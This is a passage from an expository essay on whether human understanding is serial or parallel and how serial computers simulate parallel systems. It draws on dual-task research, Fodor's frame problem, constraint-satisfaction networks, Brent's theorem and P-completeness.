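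Flower and Pylkkänen (2026), in *A Unified Neural Time Course for Words, Phrases, and Sentences*, found a similar order of events for whole sentences. They flashed four-word sentences such as "all cats are nice" to 24 people for 300 ms. From a little over 100 ms, several brain areas responded to the amount of text, whether or not it formed a sentence. Later responses depended on whether the words could combine. To test whether the words were combined in order, they checked when brain activity depended on how common each pair of neighbouring words is in English. In the left anterior temporal lobe, the frequency of "all cats" had an effect between 231 and 332 ms, and the frequency of "cats are" had an effect between 372 and 444 ms.

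They described this as a global snapshot followed by left-to-right assembly. The evidence for the serial part comes from one brain area and from a task in which people only had to say whether two strings matched. They also found no effect of the last pair of words, "are nice". Still, the result counts against the view that a sentence's meaning appears in one step, because the whole sentence was visible from the start and the combining still seems to have happened in order.

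Even if people process three words in parallel, as Mlinarič and colleagues estimate, they need at least four glances, or about a second, to read the twelve-word council sentence, so they cannot take it in with a single parallel step. Once the words are in memory, readers could still weigh the evidence about who "they" refers to in parallel. Experiments that flash pairs of words do not test this.

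### When people have to make two decisions

When people respond to two signals in quick succession, the second response is delayed. In his 1994 review, *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, Harold Pashler attributed the delay to a serial bottleneck, a stage that handles one decision at a time, although the stages before it work in parallel.

Suppose a person has to press a key when a tone sounds and name a letter when it appears. Each task alone takes 400 ms: 100 to perceive the signal, 200 to choose the response and 100 to make it. If the letter appears 50 ms after the tone, the person has perceived it by 150 ms, but they are choosing the key until 300 ms and cannot start choosing what to say until then. They name the letter 600 ms after the tone, which is 550 ms after the letter appeared instead of the usual 400. If the letter appears at least 200 ms after the tone, there is no delay.

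This account predicts that if the letter is so dim that it takes 50 ms longer to perceive, the response won't be delayed, because the person has perceived the letter by 200 ms and still has to wait until 300. But if choosing what to say takes 50 ms longer, the response should come 50 ms later. Pashler and James Johnston had confirmed this pattern in 1989. It suggests that people go on perceiving the second signal while they deal with the first, but put off deciding how to respond to it.

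In 2008 Mariano Sigman and Stanislas Dehaene looked for the bottleneck in the brain by giving people a visual task and an auditory task that overlapped in time. The overlap had little effect on roughly the first 250 ms of the brain's electrical response to the second signal. It delayed a later wave, which researchers associate with decisions and awareness, along with participants' responses to that signal. Using MRI, they linked the serial stage to a network in the parietal and frontal lobes.

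A parallel process can imitate much of this, as it can with memory search. Michael Tombu and Pierre Jolicœur proposed in 2003 that people make both decisions at once and divide a limited capacity between them. Their model predicts that the first response will also slow down when the second signal comes soon after the first, and some experiments find this. In 2001 Eric Schumacher and colleagues found that, after several practice sessions, some people could do two simple tasks together with almost no delay. So the bottleneck may be partly a habit, or a strategy for avoiding mistakes.

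Much of the premise about human understanding would still hold even with a strict bottleneck. Pressing a key and saying a letter are unrelated tasks that require separate decisions. A reader working out who "they" refers to makes one decision based on many connected considerations, and the brain could weigh all of those in parallel before the bottleneck.

### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated how fast human behaviour conveys information. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits a second. Zheng and Meister found rates of the same order for skilled video-game players and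 for people who memorise cards or solve Rubik's cubes in competitions. They estimated that the senses take in about a billion bits a second.

They linked this gap to a division between an outer brain, which handles the senses and muscles in parallel, and an inner brain, which handles one thing at a time. They guessed that the inner brain works this way because early nervous systems steered animals towards food and away from danger, and an animal can take only one path at a time.

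The same year, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in *Nature Neuroscience* that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does to control the body. A typist also stays upright, breathes and adjusts dozens of muscles for each keystroke, and none of that appears in the text. The estimate also depends on what the experimenter counts, since a typist's ten bits a second include the words but not the timing or force of the keystrokes.

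A low rate of output is weak evidence about whether thought is serial or parallel. Twelve jurors may all think for a week to reach a verdict that conveys one bit. Similarly, a reader may need an enormous amount of parallel processing to decide whether a pronoun refers to the council or the demonstrators, which is also a one-bit choice.

### Serial steps on parallel hardware

Several theories combine a parallel brain with a serial stream of thought. One is global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. Dehaene and others have since developed a version in terms of nerve cells. In this theory, many specialised processes work in parallel without awareness, for example to recognise words or prepare movements. They compete for a workspace that holds very little at a time, and whatever enters it becomes available to all of them. On this view, being conscious of something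 means that it is available in this way.

The theory explains dual-task delays as the time the second decision spends waiting for the workspace. It also fits the suggestion that people process two words in parallel but become aware of them one at a time. On this theory, a thought would feel whole because it enters the workspace as a single content, even if the brain took many steps to produce it.

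A large test in 2025 gave workspace theory mixed support. The Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of rival theories, agreed on predictions in advance and recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at pictures. The theory predicted a burst of activity when a picture vanished, as the workspace updated, but the researchers mostly failed to find one. The frontal lobes also carried less information about what people saw than the theory predicted. These results count against particular claims about how the brain implements a workspace, but they don't weaken the behavioural evidence of a bottleneck.

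In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett compared the stream of conscious thought to a virtual machine, a machine that exists as a pattern of activity on different hardware. For instance, a modern computer can run a program that behaves exactly like an old games console. Programmers often simulate parallel networks on serial computers, and Dennett proposed that the brain does the reverse, running something like a serial computer on parallel hardware. He described this serial machine as "von Neumannesque", after John von Neumann, who helped design the standard serial computer. Dennett thought people install it largely by learning a language and getting into the habit of talking to themselves.

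Dennett added that the serial computer copied one kind of human thought, because Turing modelled his machine on a human clerk. If so, the contrast between a parallel mind and a serial computer is less sharp than it looks, because deliberate reasoning also proceeds in steps. But inner speech cannot explain all the serial processing in the experiments. Sternberg's search was four times as fast as silent speech, and the delay in making two simple decisions does not obviously involve words.

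Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued in *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990) that people have time for only about a hundred steps in a row when they answer a simple question. A small circuit of nerve cells needs about 10 ms to do anything, and people can respond sensibly within about a second. Since they draw on a huge store of knowledge in that second, a great deal must happen in parallel within each step. This limit comes from the slowness of nerve cells, so it doesn't apply to a serial computer.

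Newell nevertheless made the top level of his own model of the mind serial. The model, a program called Soar, stores knowledge as rules that specify what to do or conclude under certain conditions. All the rules whose conditions are met act in parallel and add their results to a shared working memory. When no more rules apply, the program chooses one action based on these results, and the cycle starts again. Newell matched the application of a rule to about 10 ms of human time and each choice to about 100 ms. The serial choice keeps behaviour coherent, because two actions chosen independently might undo each other, and a person has only one body to carry them out.

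But coherence does not always require a serial choice. David Meyer and David Kieras built a rival program, EPIC, in which any number of rules can act at once, including those that choose responses. It still reproduces dual-task delays, which it attributes to the limits of the eyes and hands and to people holding back one response when the instructions give the other priority. The people who learned to do two tasks together with almost no delay fit EPIC better than they fit a fixed bottleneck. In both programs, though, a fact can affect a decision only if some rule brings it into working memory in time, so even a highly parallel mind of this kind bases each decision on a small part of what it knows.

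## Whether understanding needs access to everything one knows

If people base each decision on a small part of what they know, they need some way to find the right part. For the council sentence, the right part is usually the fact that councils are responsible for public order, but almost anything else a reader knows could matter. Suppose a reader remembers that a rival group attacked these demonstrators last month, and that the demonstrators now refuse to march without a police escort, which the council can't afford. This reader may well conclude that the demonstrators were the ones who feared violence. The sentence doesn't mention the attack, so the reader had no obvious reason to search their memory for it.

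The American philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that a computer could draw on everything it knows in the way people seem to. His objection concerns the non-local side of the premise that people process many interdependent ideas together, not whether a computer takes one step at a time. He raised it despite having spent decades defending the theory that thinking is a kind of computation.

### Fodor's argument

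Fodor (2000), in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way*, distinguished local mental processes, such as working out the grammar of a sentence, from global ones, such as deciding what to believe. He thought that computation explained the local ones fairly well and the global ones hardly at all. His argument, which builds on his earlier book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), goes roughly like this:

1. When people decide what to believe, any belief may turn out to bear on any other.
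2. What they should believe also depends on features of the whole set of beliefs, such as how simple it is.
3. A classical computer responds only to the form of the symbols it is working on.
4. The form of a symbol stays the same whatever surrounds it, but the effect of a belief on the simplicity of the whole depends on the other beliefs.
5. So a classical computer cannot reproduce the way people decide what to believe.

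Fodor called a system isotropic if any belief in it may bear on any other, as line 1 claims. He took line 2 from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who held that our beliefs are all connected and are tested against experience together. The psychologist Steven Pinker gives an example in *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005). If physicists revised their account of radioactive decay, archaeologists might have to change the dates of cave paintings. That could change our view of how old art is, then of whether all cultures have it, and finally of what art is, even though no physics textbook mentions the definition of art.

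In line 3, a "classical computer" means a computer that applies rules to structured symbols, much as a logician does. From "if it rains, the march is off" and "it rains", it can derive "the march is off" by checking that the words after "if" match the second sentence. It doesn't need any information about rain, or anything else in its memory, to do this.

Fodor's example for line 4 is the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow. This thought complicates your plans if you intend to sail to Chicago, but not if you intend to drive. The same symbols express the thought in both cases, so Fodor asked how a machine that responds only to those symbols could register the difference.

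One solution is to treat the entire set of beliefs as a single symbol whose form includes all the relations among the beliefs. Fodor allowed for this, but he thought that a person's beliefs were "vastly too large a space to have to search" for every decision. He therefore objected that a computer working on a few beliefs at a time misses features of the whole, and that one working on all of them takes too long. Only the first objection would show that a computer cannot reach the right answer, since the second is about speed, like the one McClelland and colleagues made against sequential machines.

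### Contributions and results

Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, argue that Fodor confused what a belief contributes with what results from that contribution. Adding a gram of matter to the Moon hardly changes its size, but adding the same amount to a star on the brink of collapse may change the star's size enormously.

Fodor discussed a similar case. Adding the sentence "John loves Mary" to a text makes an odd word count even and an even one odd, but it always adds three words, and a machine can count them without looking at the rest of the text. Fodor denied that simplicity works like this, because a thought does not add the same amount of complexity to every plan. Ludwig and Schneider reply that it doesn't have to. They measure the simplicity of a shape by counting its sides. A square that fills the notch in an L-shaped figure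 reduces its sides from six to four, but the same square added elsewhere can increase the number.

A simple travel program shows how this would work for the sailing trip. It stores a list of the conditions each plan depends on and compares any news with that list. "No wind" conflicts with a condition for sailing but with none for driving, so the same symbols affect only one plan, even though each comparison involves just two items.

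Ludwig and Schneider treat it as an open research question whether all features of whole sets of beliefs work this way, but they have shown that lines 3 and 4 don't establish line 5. Their reply doesn't explain how "wind" got onto the list. In the travel program, a programmer put it there. People can see that something matters to a plan even if nobody has told them so in advance, and a theory of this ability has to explain how they find the relevant facts.

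### The frame problem

Philosophers often call this difficulty the frame problem, which began as a technical puzzle in logic. In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe actions in mathematical logic so that programs could reason about them. To describe painting a door, you have to state that its colour changes. But this doesn't logically imply that everything else stays the same, so you also have to state that the door keeps its shape and that the sun goes on shining. A description of 100 actions and 1,000 facts could need up to 100,000 such statements, nearly all of them trivial.

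The natural remedy is a general rule that things stay as they are unless something changes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains why ordinary logic cannot express this rule. The rule has an open-ended list of exceptions, such as an object changing colour when it is moved into a pot of paint, and in ordinary logic a new statement can never cancel an old conclusion. Researchers therefore developed logics in which it can. Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, report that these logics more or less solved the original problem in the 1990s.

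The wider problem, which interested Fodor, is how anyone finds the relevant facts without going through all the irrelevant ones. Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a robot that has to fetch an object from a room where a bomb is about to explode. The object and the bomb are on the same wagon. The first robot pulls the wagon out without noticing that the bomb will come too. The second is designed to work out all the consequences of its actions. It has just proved that pulling the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting on a proof about how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb goes off. The third has instructions to ignore irrelevant consequences, but it is still listing thousands of them to ignore when the bomb explodes.

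Fodor called this Hamlet's problem, the problem of when to stop thinking. Ludwig and Schneider stress that it differs from the argument about the form of symbols. The third robot could represent the relevant facts and, with unlimited time, would get to the right answer. The difficulty is that people find what is relevant within seconds, and nobody had a convincing account of how a computer could do the same.

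### Dreyfus on background awareness

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus rejected the picture of a mind searching through facts. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) argued that people experience objects "as already interrelated and full of meaning", rather than taking in isolated facts and then working out how they are connected. On this view, someone who walks into a council chamber sees a meeting in progress before noticing details such as the number of chairs, if they notice them at all.

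Dreyfus used chess to contrast background awareness with step-by-step search. A strong player sees that one area of the board looks promising, while remaining vaguely aware of the other pieces and of how the game has gone. Only then does the player count out possible moves. Chess programs of the time counted out moves from the start. Dreyfus, who drew on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, traced this awareness to the skills of a living body.

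Dreyfus's description of the chess player may be accurate, but it describes experience. A player who simply notices a weak position could be noticing the result of many steps they are unaware of, just as people seem to be unaware of the steps they take in Sternberg's memory experiments. Dreyfus's argument also applies to parallel computation, because he objected to machines that apply explicit rules to separate facts, and a thousand processors could do this in parallel. He accepted that a digital computer can, in principle, reproduce any process that someone can write down as instructions for handling discrete elements, but he doubted that anyone could write down human know-how in this way.

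In 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion, largely by examining enormous numbers of positions, which undermined the view that counting out moves could never be enough. Dreyfus had a better case with the council sentence, because the rules of chess limit what can matter and a reader of that sentence has no such limit. Programs have since become much better at open-ended tasks, mostly by learning from examples rather than from facts and rules that people wrote down. This fits his diagnosis, even though digital computers did the learning.

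### How much people take into account

Pinker thought Fodor overestimated people and underestimated computers. Many of Fodor's examples came from the history of science, such as the discovery that heavier objects don't necessarily fall faster. Pinker pointed out that thousands of scientists make such discoveries over centuries, using instruments and criticising one another's work, whereas a person makes an everyday inference alone and in a few seconds.

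Fodor had anticipated this objection and replied that the structure of human thought is very unlikely to have changed radically a few hundred years ago, when modern science began. Pinker considered this irrelevant because he was comparing one mind with an institution, not ancient minds with modern ones. But Fodor's reply has some force, because the first person to connect two seemingly unrelated facts does so with an ordinary brain.

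Fodor and Pinker also disagreed about rules of thumb. A person might avoid searching everything they know by using a rule that usually works, such as taking an expert's advice. Fodor replied that choosing the rule raises the same problem. If Jones recommends investing in potatoes, someone who follows his advice can stop thinking about the potato market, but they have to decide how much to trust Jones, and anything they know about him may bear on that. Pinker answered that this assumes people make such decisions reliably. He noted that in the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s, people invested because everyone else did, or because a brother-in-law or a confident stranger on the telephone told them to.

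That is a good answer if the question is whether a computer could do as well as people, because it would need to match only what people achieve, mistakes included. But people often do bring the right fact to mind, and their mistakes don't explain how. Pinker explains this by saying that the mind sorts the world into domains and reasons about each in its own way. People predict what a rock will do from its size and shape, and what a person will do from that person's opinions and wishes. This greatly narrows the search, but it helps less when the relevant fact comes from an unexpected domain, as with radioactive decay and the definition of art.

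Fodor wrote in a 2005 reply to Pinker that his own book diagnosed "a pattern of failures" that he thought was obvious. Read that way, the argument generalises from what computational psychology had failed to do by 2000. Such an argument weakens when the failures stop, and language models now routinely use relevant facts to answer questions about almost any subject.

### Finding a fact without checking them all

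Shanahan and Baars asked why a large store of beliefs should be a problem. Suppose a program keeps a million items in alphabetical order. To find one, it looks at the middle item, discards the half that cannot contain the target, and repeats. This takes at most about 20 comparisons, and a store of a billion items takes about 30. Search engines use better methods to find, in a fraction of a second, every page that contains certain words. Such a search is serial, and also non-local, since the program can jump to any item in the store.

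An index works only if the right fact is stored under something that the question mentions. The memory of last month's attack is easy to find, because it concerns demonstrators and violence, and the council sentence mentions both. A conclusion that nobody has drawn yet is harder to find. A reader may know that the march will pass the football stadium, and that two rival clubs will play there that day, without having put the two facts together. Shanahan and Baars point out that people often miss such conclusions too, so a theory of the mind does not have to explain how they find all of them. They think the main question is how people manage to select relevant information from so many domains at all.

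Shanahan and Baars answer with Baars's global workspace theory, in which many specialised processes compete to put information into a small shared workspace. They propose that someone can see an elephant in an inkblot because a process devoted to elephant shapes is always running and responds strongly when such a shape appears. The alternative would be for one central process to check whether the blot is a face, then whether it is a butterfly, and so on until it got to elephants. In their account, no part of the system has to go through everything and decide what is relevant. Each process only rates how well its own information fits, and the highest rating wins.

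This design avoids the absurdity of Dennett's third robot, but it depends on good ratings. A process that rates itself too highly will crowd out the others, so the design needs an explanation of how the ratings come to be accurate. It also does not strictly require parallel hardware. A serial computer could let ten thousand specialised processes rate themselves in turn and then choose the highest. This would take about ten thousand times as many sequential steps, which could be too slow for a brain whose cells take milliseconds to act but manageable for a computer.

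The philosopher Richard Samuels defended classical theories more directly in *Classical Computationalism and the Many Problems of Cognitive Relevance* (2010). He argued that some versions of the problem exaggerate how good people are at finding what is relevant, while others assume that classical theories make claims they don't need to make. He thought the remaining versions were hard research questions, but ones that every theory of the mind has to answer.

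### Why Fodor thought neural networks no better off

Neural networks seem a natural alternative because each unit can respond to many others at once, but Fodor called the approach "simply hopeless". He and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn had argued in 1988 that such networks cannot properly represent the structure of a thought. Anyone who can think that the council feared the demonstrators can also think that the demonstrators feared the council. In a simple network with one unit each for "council", "feared" and "demonstrators", the same three units would be on for both thoughts.

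Fodor had a further objection about whole sets of beliefs. We can say that "metals are solid" is central to one theory and unimportant to another only if both theories contain the same belief. But in the kind of network he had in mind, a unit is defined by its connections to other units, so it would not count as the same unit in a different network. He therefore thought that classical symbols could not reflect the difference context makes to a belief, and that networks could not represent the same belief in different contexts.

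Shanahan and Baars also accept that using neural networks does not by itself remove the frame problem. A network with a billion units still has to let the right ones influence the result.

Pinker agreed with Fodor about the networks that were most popular among psychologists at the time. But he pointed out that researchers had been building networks of structured symbols since the 1970s, and had later built hybrids that combine the strengths of both approaches. Today's language models are also neural networks, and they distinguish the council's fear from the demonstrators' partly through attention, a mechanism that lets the processing of each word draw on other words in the text.

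Even if Fodor's argument completely refuted classical theories, it would not show that a computer cannot do what people do. His argument applies to systems whose symbols stand for beliefs. A digital computer running a neural network also applies simple rules to symbols, but those symbols stand for the strengths of connections.

### Letting the evidence settle

Pinker's main example of a system Fodor had overlooked was a constraint satisfaction network, in which many pieces of evidence support or inhibit one another until the network settles on an interpretation. One such network interprets a line drawing of a cube, which people can see in two ways. Each unit stands for a possible reading of one part of the drawing, such as "this corner is nearer than that one". Units whose readings fit the same cube excite each other, and units whose readings conflict inhibit each other. The network ends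 up with one complete cube, although no unit represents the whole drawing.

The psychologist Walter Kintsch based a theory of reading on the same idea in 1988. In his model, a reader first forms a rough collection of ideas from the text and from whatever the words bring to mind, including much that is irrelevant. The ideas then excite or inhibit one another until only those that fit together remain. In experiments that Kintsch drew on, people read that all the buildings had collapsed except the mint. At first, the word "mint" made it easier to recognise both "money" and "candy", but within half a second it helped only with "money". If he was right, readers don't need to know in advance which associations are relevant.

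The council sentence needs only two units, one for "they = council" and one for "they = demonstrators". Suppose the council unit receives evidence of 3, from the verb "feared" and from what the reader knows about councils. The demonstrators unit receives evidence of 1, because the demonstrators were mentioned most recently. When either unit is on, it reduces the other's input by 2. A unit is set to on if its net input is above 0 and to off otherwise.

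Both units are off at first. If they update together, both turn on, because neither is inhibiting the other yet and the inputs are 3 to the council unit and 1 to the demonstrators unit. At the next update, the council unit's input is 3 − 2 = 1, so it stays on, and the demonstrators unit's input is 1 − 2 = −1, so it turns off. After that nothing changes. The table shows their states when they update together and when they take turns. The first digit in each pair is the council unit and the second is the demonstrators unit, with 1 for on and 0 for off.

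| Evidence for council and demonstrators | Order of updating | Successive states | Final reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | both together | 00, 11, 10 | council |
| 3 and 1 | council first | 00, 10 | council |
| 3 and 1 | demonstrators first | 00, 01, 11, 10 | council |
| 2 and 1 | both together | 00, 11, 00, 11, and so on | none |
| 2 and 1 | council first | 00, 10 | council |
| 2 and 1 | demonstrators first | 00, 01 | demonstrators |

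With evidence of 3 and 1, the update order doesn't affect the result. With evidence of 2 and 1, units that update simultaneously turn on, turn each other off, and repeat this forever. If they update one at a time, the network always settles, but whichever unit updates first stays on.

We can see why by giving each state of the network a score, which is the total evidence for the units that are on, minus 2 if both are on. A unit's net input is the amount it adds to the score by being on. So if the units update one at a time, no update can lower the score, and the network must eventually stop changing. The physicist John Hopfield proved this in 1982 for networks of any size, provided that the two units in every pair affect each other equally and no unit acts on itself. If both units update together, each responds to the other's old state, and the score can fall. With evidence of 2 and 1, the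 score rises from 0 to 1 when both units come on and falls back to 0 when both go off.

The network may also stop at a score that is not the highest. With evidence of 2 and 1, the council reading scores 2 and the demonstrators reading 1, but once the demonstrators unit is on, neither unit can raise the score by changing on its own. Such dependence on order need not be a fault in a model of people. Shanahan and Baars describe LISA, a program for finding analogies that searches memory in parallel but compares the parts of two situations a few at a time. It matches human performance more closely than earlier programs that compared all the parts at once, and, like people, it is sensitive to the order in which it considers the parts.

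The score is a property of the whole network, and no unit calculates it. Each unit responds only to its own input, yet together they reach a state that depends on everything in the network. This small example shows that local steps can be sensitive to features of the whole. It also shows that interdependent units need not update simultaneously. Whether each unit stays on depends on the other, but the network reaches a stable reading when they update one after the other, and in one case it does so only if they update this way.

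However, a network can weigh only the evidence it contains. A network that linked every pair of a million beliefs would have about 500 billion links. A serial computer that handled a billion links a second would take more than eight minutes to go through them once, which is much too slow for conversation, though it could still get the answer. Programs that search for useful analogies have a similar problem. Shanahan and Baars discuss one, based on constraint satisfaction, that in the worst case could take a hundred times as long to compare ten times as many memories.

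Kintsch's model keeps the network small by including only what the words of the text bring to mind. The reader therefore needs a memory from which a few words can call up any item, and a serial computer with a good index has one. This selection leaves some relevant facts out of the network. If the words of the council sentence don't remind a reader of last month's attack, the evidence stays at 3 to 1, and the reader will take "they" to be the council whether the units update together or in turn.

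## How a serial machine reproduces a parallel one

With evidence of 2 and 1, the council network settled if its two units took turns, but not if they updated together. A serial machine might seem able to produce only the version that settles. It can produce both, because it doesn't have to replace a unit's state as soon as it has calculated a new one. The standard method goes like this:

1. Write the current state of every unit in a list.
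2. Go through the units one at a time. Work out each unit's new state from the list of old states, and write the result in a separate list.
3. When the new list is complete, make it the current list and return to step 2.

The program needs separate lists for the old and new values. Suppose two units copy each other at every tick of a clock, starting at 1 and 0. They should swap to 0 and 1, then swap back, and so on. If the program has only one list and updates the first unit first, it gets 0 and 0. The 1 that the second unit should copy has been overwritten, so both units stay at 0 forever. If the program updates the second unit first, both stay at 1 instead. With two lists, the program reads 1 and 0 from the old list and writes 0 and 1 to the new one, whichever unit it updates first.

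The same method reproduces the council network that never settles. When the program gets to the demonstrators unit, the old list still shows the council unit as off, so the program writes 1 for both units. In the next round it writes 0 for both, and it keeps alternating for as long as it runs.

Programmers sometimes use a single list on purpose. Snyder (1986), in *Type Architectures, Shared Memory, and the Corollary of Modest Potential*, discusses a common method for solving large systems of equations, which repeatedly replaces every number in a grid with a weighted average of itself and its four neighbours. To save memory, the usual program writes the new values over the old ones in the same grid. It works along the rows, so when it gets to a number, it has already replaced the neighbours above and to the left, but not those below and to the right. Another program colours the grid like a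 checkerboard and updates all the red squares, then all the black ones. The neighbours of a red square are all black, so the order within a colour makes no difference. A serial machine can run either program, but Snyder stresses that they are different algorithms and that reordering the steps of one cannot produce the other.

### What the simulation keeps

The method always works for units that update in rounds. The program and the parallel system start in the same state. If they match after any given round, the program works out the next round from the same values with the same rules, so they match after that one too. Even if each unit's next state depends on all the others, the program gives the right result, though it takes longer because it has to read the whole old list for each unit.

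The serial program is therefore output equivalent to the parallel system, and also step equivalent if we count only the finished lists. The clerk who wrote out the rows of lamps used this method.

Parallel computers fit the same scheme. In the model that theorists use most, many processors share one memory. *Limits to Parallel Computation* (Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo, 1995) describes each instruction as a cycle in which the processors read from the shared memory, then compute, then write. A serial machine can go through the processors one by one, as long as it holds back all the writes until every processor has read. If two processors try to write different values in the same place at once, the model needs a rule, for example that the write from the lowest-numbered processor succeeds. The serial machine can apply the same rule. In one version of the model, any of the competing writes may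 succeed, so the parallel machine may give different results on different runs, and the serial machine gives one of the possible results.

The simulation doesn't preserve speed, and the units no longer change at the same instant. Halfway through a serial round for the row of lamps, the computer's memory contains the complete old row and only part of the new one. A program can switch to the new row all at once by changing a single entry that records which row is current, but it calculates the parts of that row at different times. These timing differences can't affect anything inside the simulated system, because every simulated unit responds only to the old row.

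Nerve cells do not update in rounds, so programs that simulate them divide time into very short steps and calculate approximate values at each one. Whether some natural processes cannot be simulated this way is a separate dispute.

### How much longer it takes

If a parallel computer with *P* processors runs for *T* steps, it performs at most *P* × *T* operations, and a serial machine can perform them one after another. A computation that takes 1,000 processors 50 steps needs at most 50,000 serial operations, plus some bookkeeping. It often needs far fewer, because many processors may be idle much of the time.

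Brent, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, proved a more precise result in 1974, now known as Brent's theorem. Suppose a computation has *q* operations in total and takes *t* steps when there are enough processors. With only *p* processors, it takes at most

*t* + (*q* − *t*)/*p* steps.

For example, to add 16 numbers in parallel, eight processors can each add a pair, four can add the resulting pairs, then two, then one. This takes 15 operations in four steps. With three processors, the eight additions of the first step take three rounds, the next four take two, and the last two steps take one round each. The total is seven rounds, within Brent's limit of 4 + 11/3, or about 7.7. With one processor, the limit is 4 + 11 = 15, the total number of operations.

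The proof applies the same reasoning to every step. If a step contains *s* operations, *p* processors can do it in *s*/*p* rounds, rounded up. Rounding up adds at most 1 − 1/*p* of a round. Over *t* steps, the total is at most *q*/*p* + *t*(1 − 1/*p*), which equals Brent's formula. Brent ignored the time processors spend fetching data and communicating, which can be considerable in real machines.

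The same reasoning limits how much parallel hardware can help. Snyder points out that *p* processors can speed up the best serial solution by at most a factor of *p*. If they did better, a serial machine could simulate them and beat the best serial solution, which is impossible. He also calculates that if a problem's number of steps grows with the fourth power of its size, handling a problem 100 times as large in the same time takes at least 100 million processors.

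The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, according to Gawrylewski in *The brain, solved*, and they work in parallel. Suppose a program represents each synapse as a number and updates all of them 1,000 times per simulated second. Each simulated second then takes 10¹⁴ × 1,000 = 10¹⁷ updates. A serial machine that performs a billion updates a second needs 100 million seconds for this, or a little over three years. A person reads the council sentence in about a second, so the machine would need about three years to simulate a brain reading it.

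A better serial program could be much faster. In many models a synapse has an effect only when the cell before it fires, so the program can skip inactive synapses without changing the result. If each cell fires once a second on average, the machine has only 10¹⁴ synaptic events to calculate per simulated second, which would take 28 hours. Updating 86 billion cells 1,000 times would take another 24 hours. But a program that also simulated the chemistry inside each synapse would be far slower than the original estimate.

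Parallel hardware reduces the time in line with Brent's formula. If communication took no time, 100 million processors that each perform a billion updates a second would complete all 10¹⁷ updates in about one second.

Newell put the speed of nerve cells at about 10 ms per step. At that speed, 10¹⁷ updates done one after another would take more than 30 million years.

### Why the reverse is harder

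Any parallel computation can run serially with a known slowdown. The reverse would be a guarantee that any serial computation runs much faster with enough processors, and theorists doubt that this is true. They state the question using two classes of problems:

- P contains the yes-or-no problems that a serial machine can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square or cube.
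- NC contains the problems that a parallel machine can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the *logarithm* of the input size, while the number of processors grows no faster than a fixed power of the size itself.

The logarithm is roughly the number of times you can halve a number before reaching 1, so it is about 10 for a thousand and 20 for a million. NC is short for "Nick's Class", after the computer scientist Nicholas Pippenger.

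Parallel hardware can sort much faster than serial hardware. To sort 1,000 different numbers, Greenlaw and colleagues would use a million processors, one for every pair, each checking which of its two numbers is larger. For each number, a group of processors then counts how many others are smaller, adding in pairs as in the example above, which takes about ten rounds. That count gives the number's place in the sorted list, and one more round puts all the numbers in position. A good serial method needs roughly 10,000 comparisons.

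Some tasks that look serial can be done in parallel. One example is following a list of 1,000 instructions for a light switch, each of which is "leave it", "flip it", "turn it on" or "turn it off". Any two neighbouring instructions can be combined into one, since "flip it" twice means "leave it", and "turn it on" followed by "flip it" means "turn it off". If 500 processors each combine a pair, 500 instructions remain. After ten rounds only one remains, and carrying it out puts the switch in its final position.

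This works because one switch has only two positions. With 100 switches, and instructions such as "turn on switch 7 if switches 12 and 40 are both on", a processor that starts in the middle of the list could find the switches in any of 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of positions. Nobody has found a general way to summarise such a block of instructions briefly enough to be useful.

Theorists study this difficulty with the circuit value problem. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that each turn one or two bits into one bit. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The problem is to work out whether a particular output is 1, given the circuit and its inputs. A serial machine can do this in one pass, evaluating each gate after the gates that feed it. A parallel machine can evaluate all the gates in a layer at once, so a circuit with a million gates in 20 layers takes only 20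 rounds. But if the million gates form 500,000 layers, this method takes 500,000 rounds.

In 1975 Richard Ladner proved that the circuit value problem is P-complete, meaning that it is in P and that a fast parallel procedure can translate every other problem in P into it. The idea behind the proof is that a run of any program corresponds to one huge circuit, with a copy of the computer's logic gates for each step. A fast parallel method for evaluating all circuits would therefore let us solve every problem in P quickly in parallel, and NC and P would be the same class.

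Most theorists believe that the two classes are different and that P-complete problems are inherently serial. But Greenlaw and colleagues wrote in 1995 that they knew of no problem that anyone had proved inherently serial, and UNLV's undated course page *Computer Science 456/656* also describes the question as open.

The evidence for the belief is mostly that attempts to find fast general methods have failed. The best known general methods reduce a serial computation of *T* steps to about the square root of *T*, but they need an enormous number of processors. A million steps becomes roughly a thousand, with more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ processors, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Much faster methods are known only for restricted machines, such as those that, like the light switch, carry very little information from one step to the next.

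So parallel hardware has no general advantage in what it can compute. If the time and the number of processors both grow no faster than a fixed power of the input size, parallel machines solve exactly the problems in P. Their advantage is speed, and some problems probably can't be sped up much. These results are a weak guide to the brain, because P and NC describe how time grows as inputs get larger without limit, whereas brains have a fixed size and most sentences are short.

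### Simulated brains

Neuroscientists use these methods to simulate real nervous systems. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons of an adult fruit fly, with connections taken from a map made with electron microscopes. Each neuron has a voltage that drifts towards −52 millivolts when it receives no input. When a neuron that connects to it fires, its voltage starts to rise or fall 1.8 ms later, by an amount that depends on the number of synapses between them. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to −52 and stays inactive for 2.2 ms. Because of the delay, neurons cannot affect one another within a time step shorter than 1.8 ms, so a serial program can update them in any order during that step.

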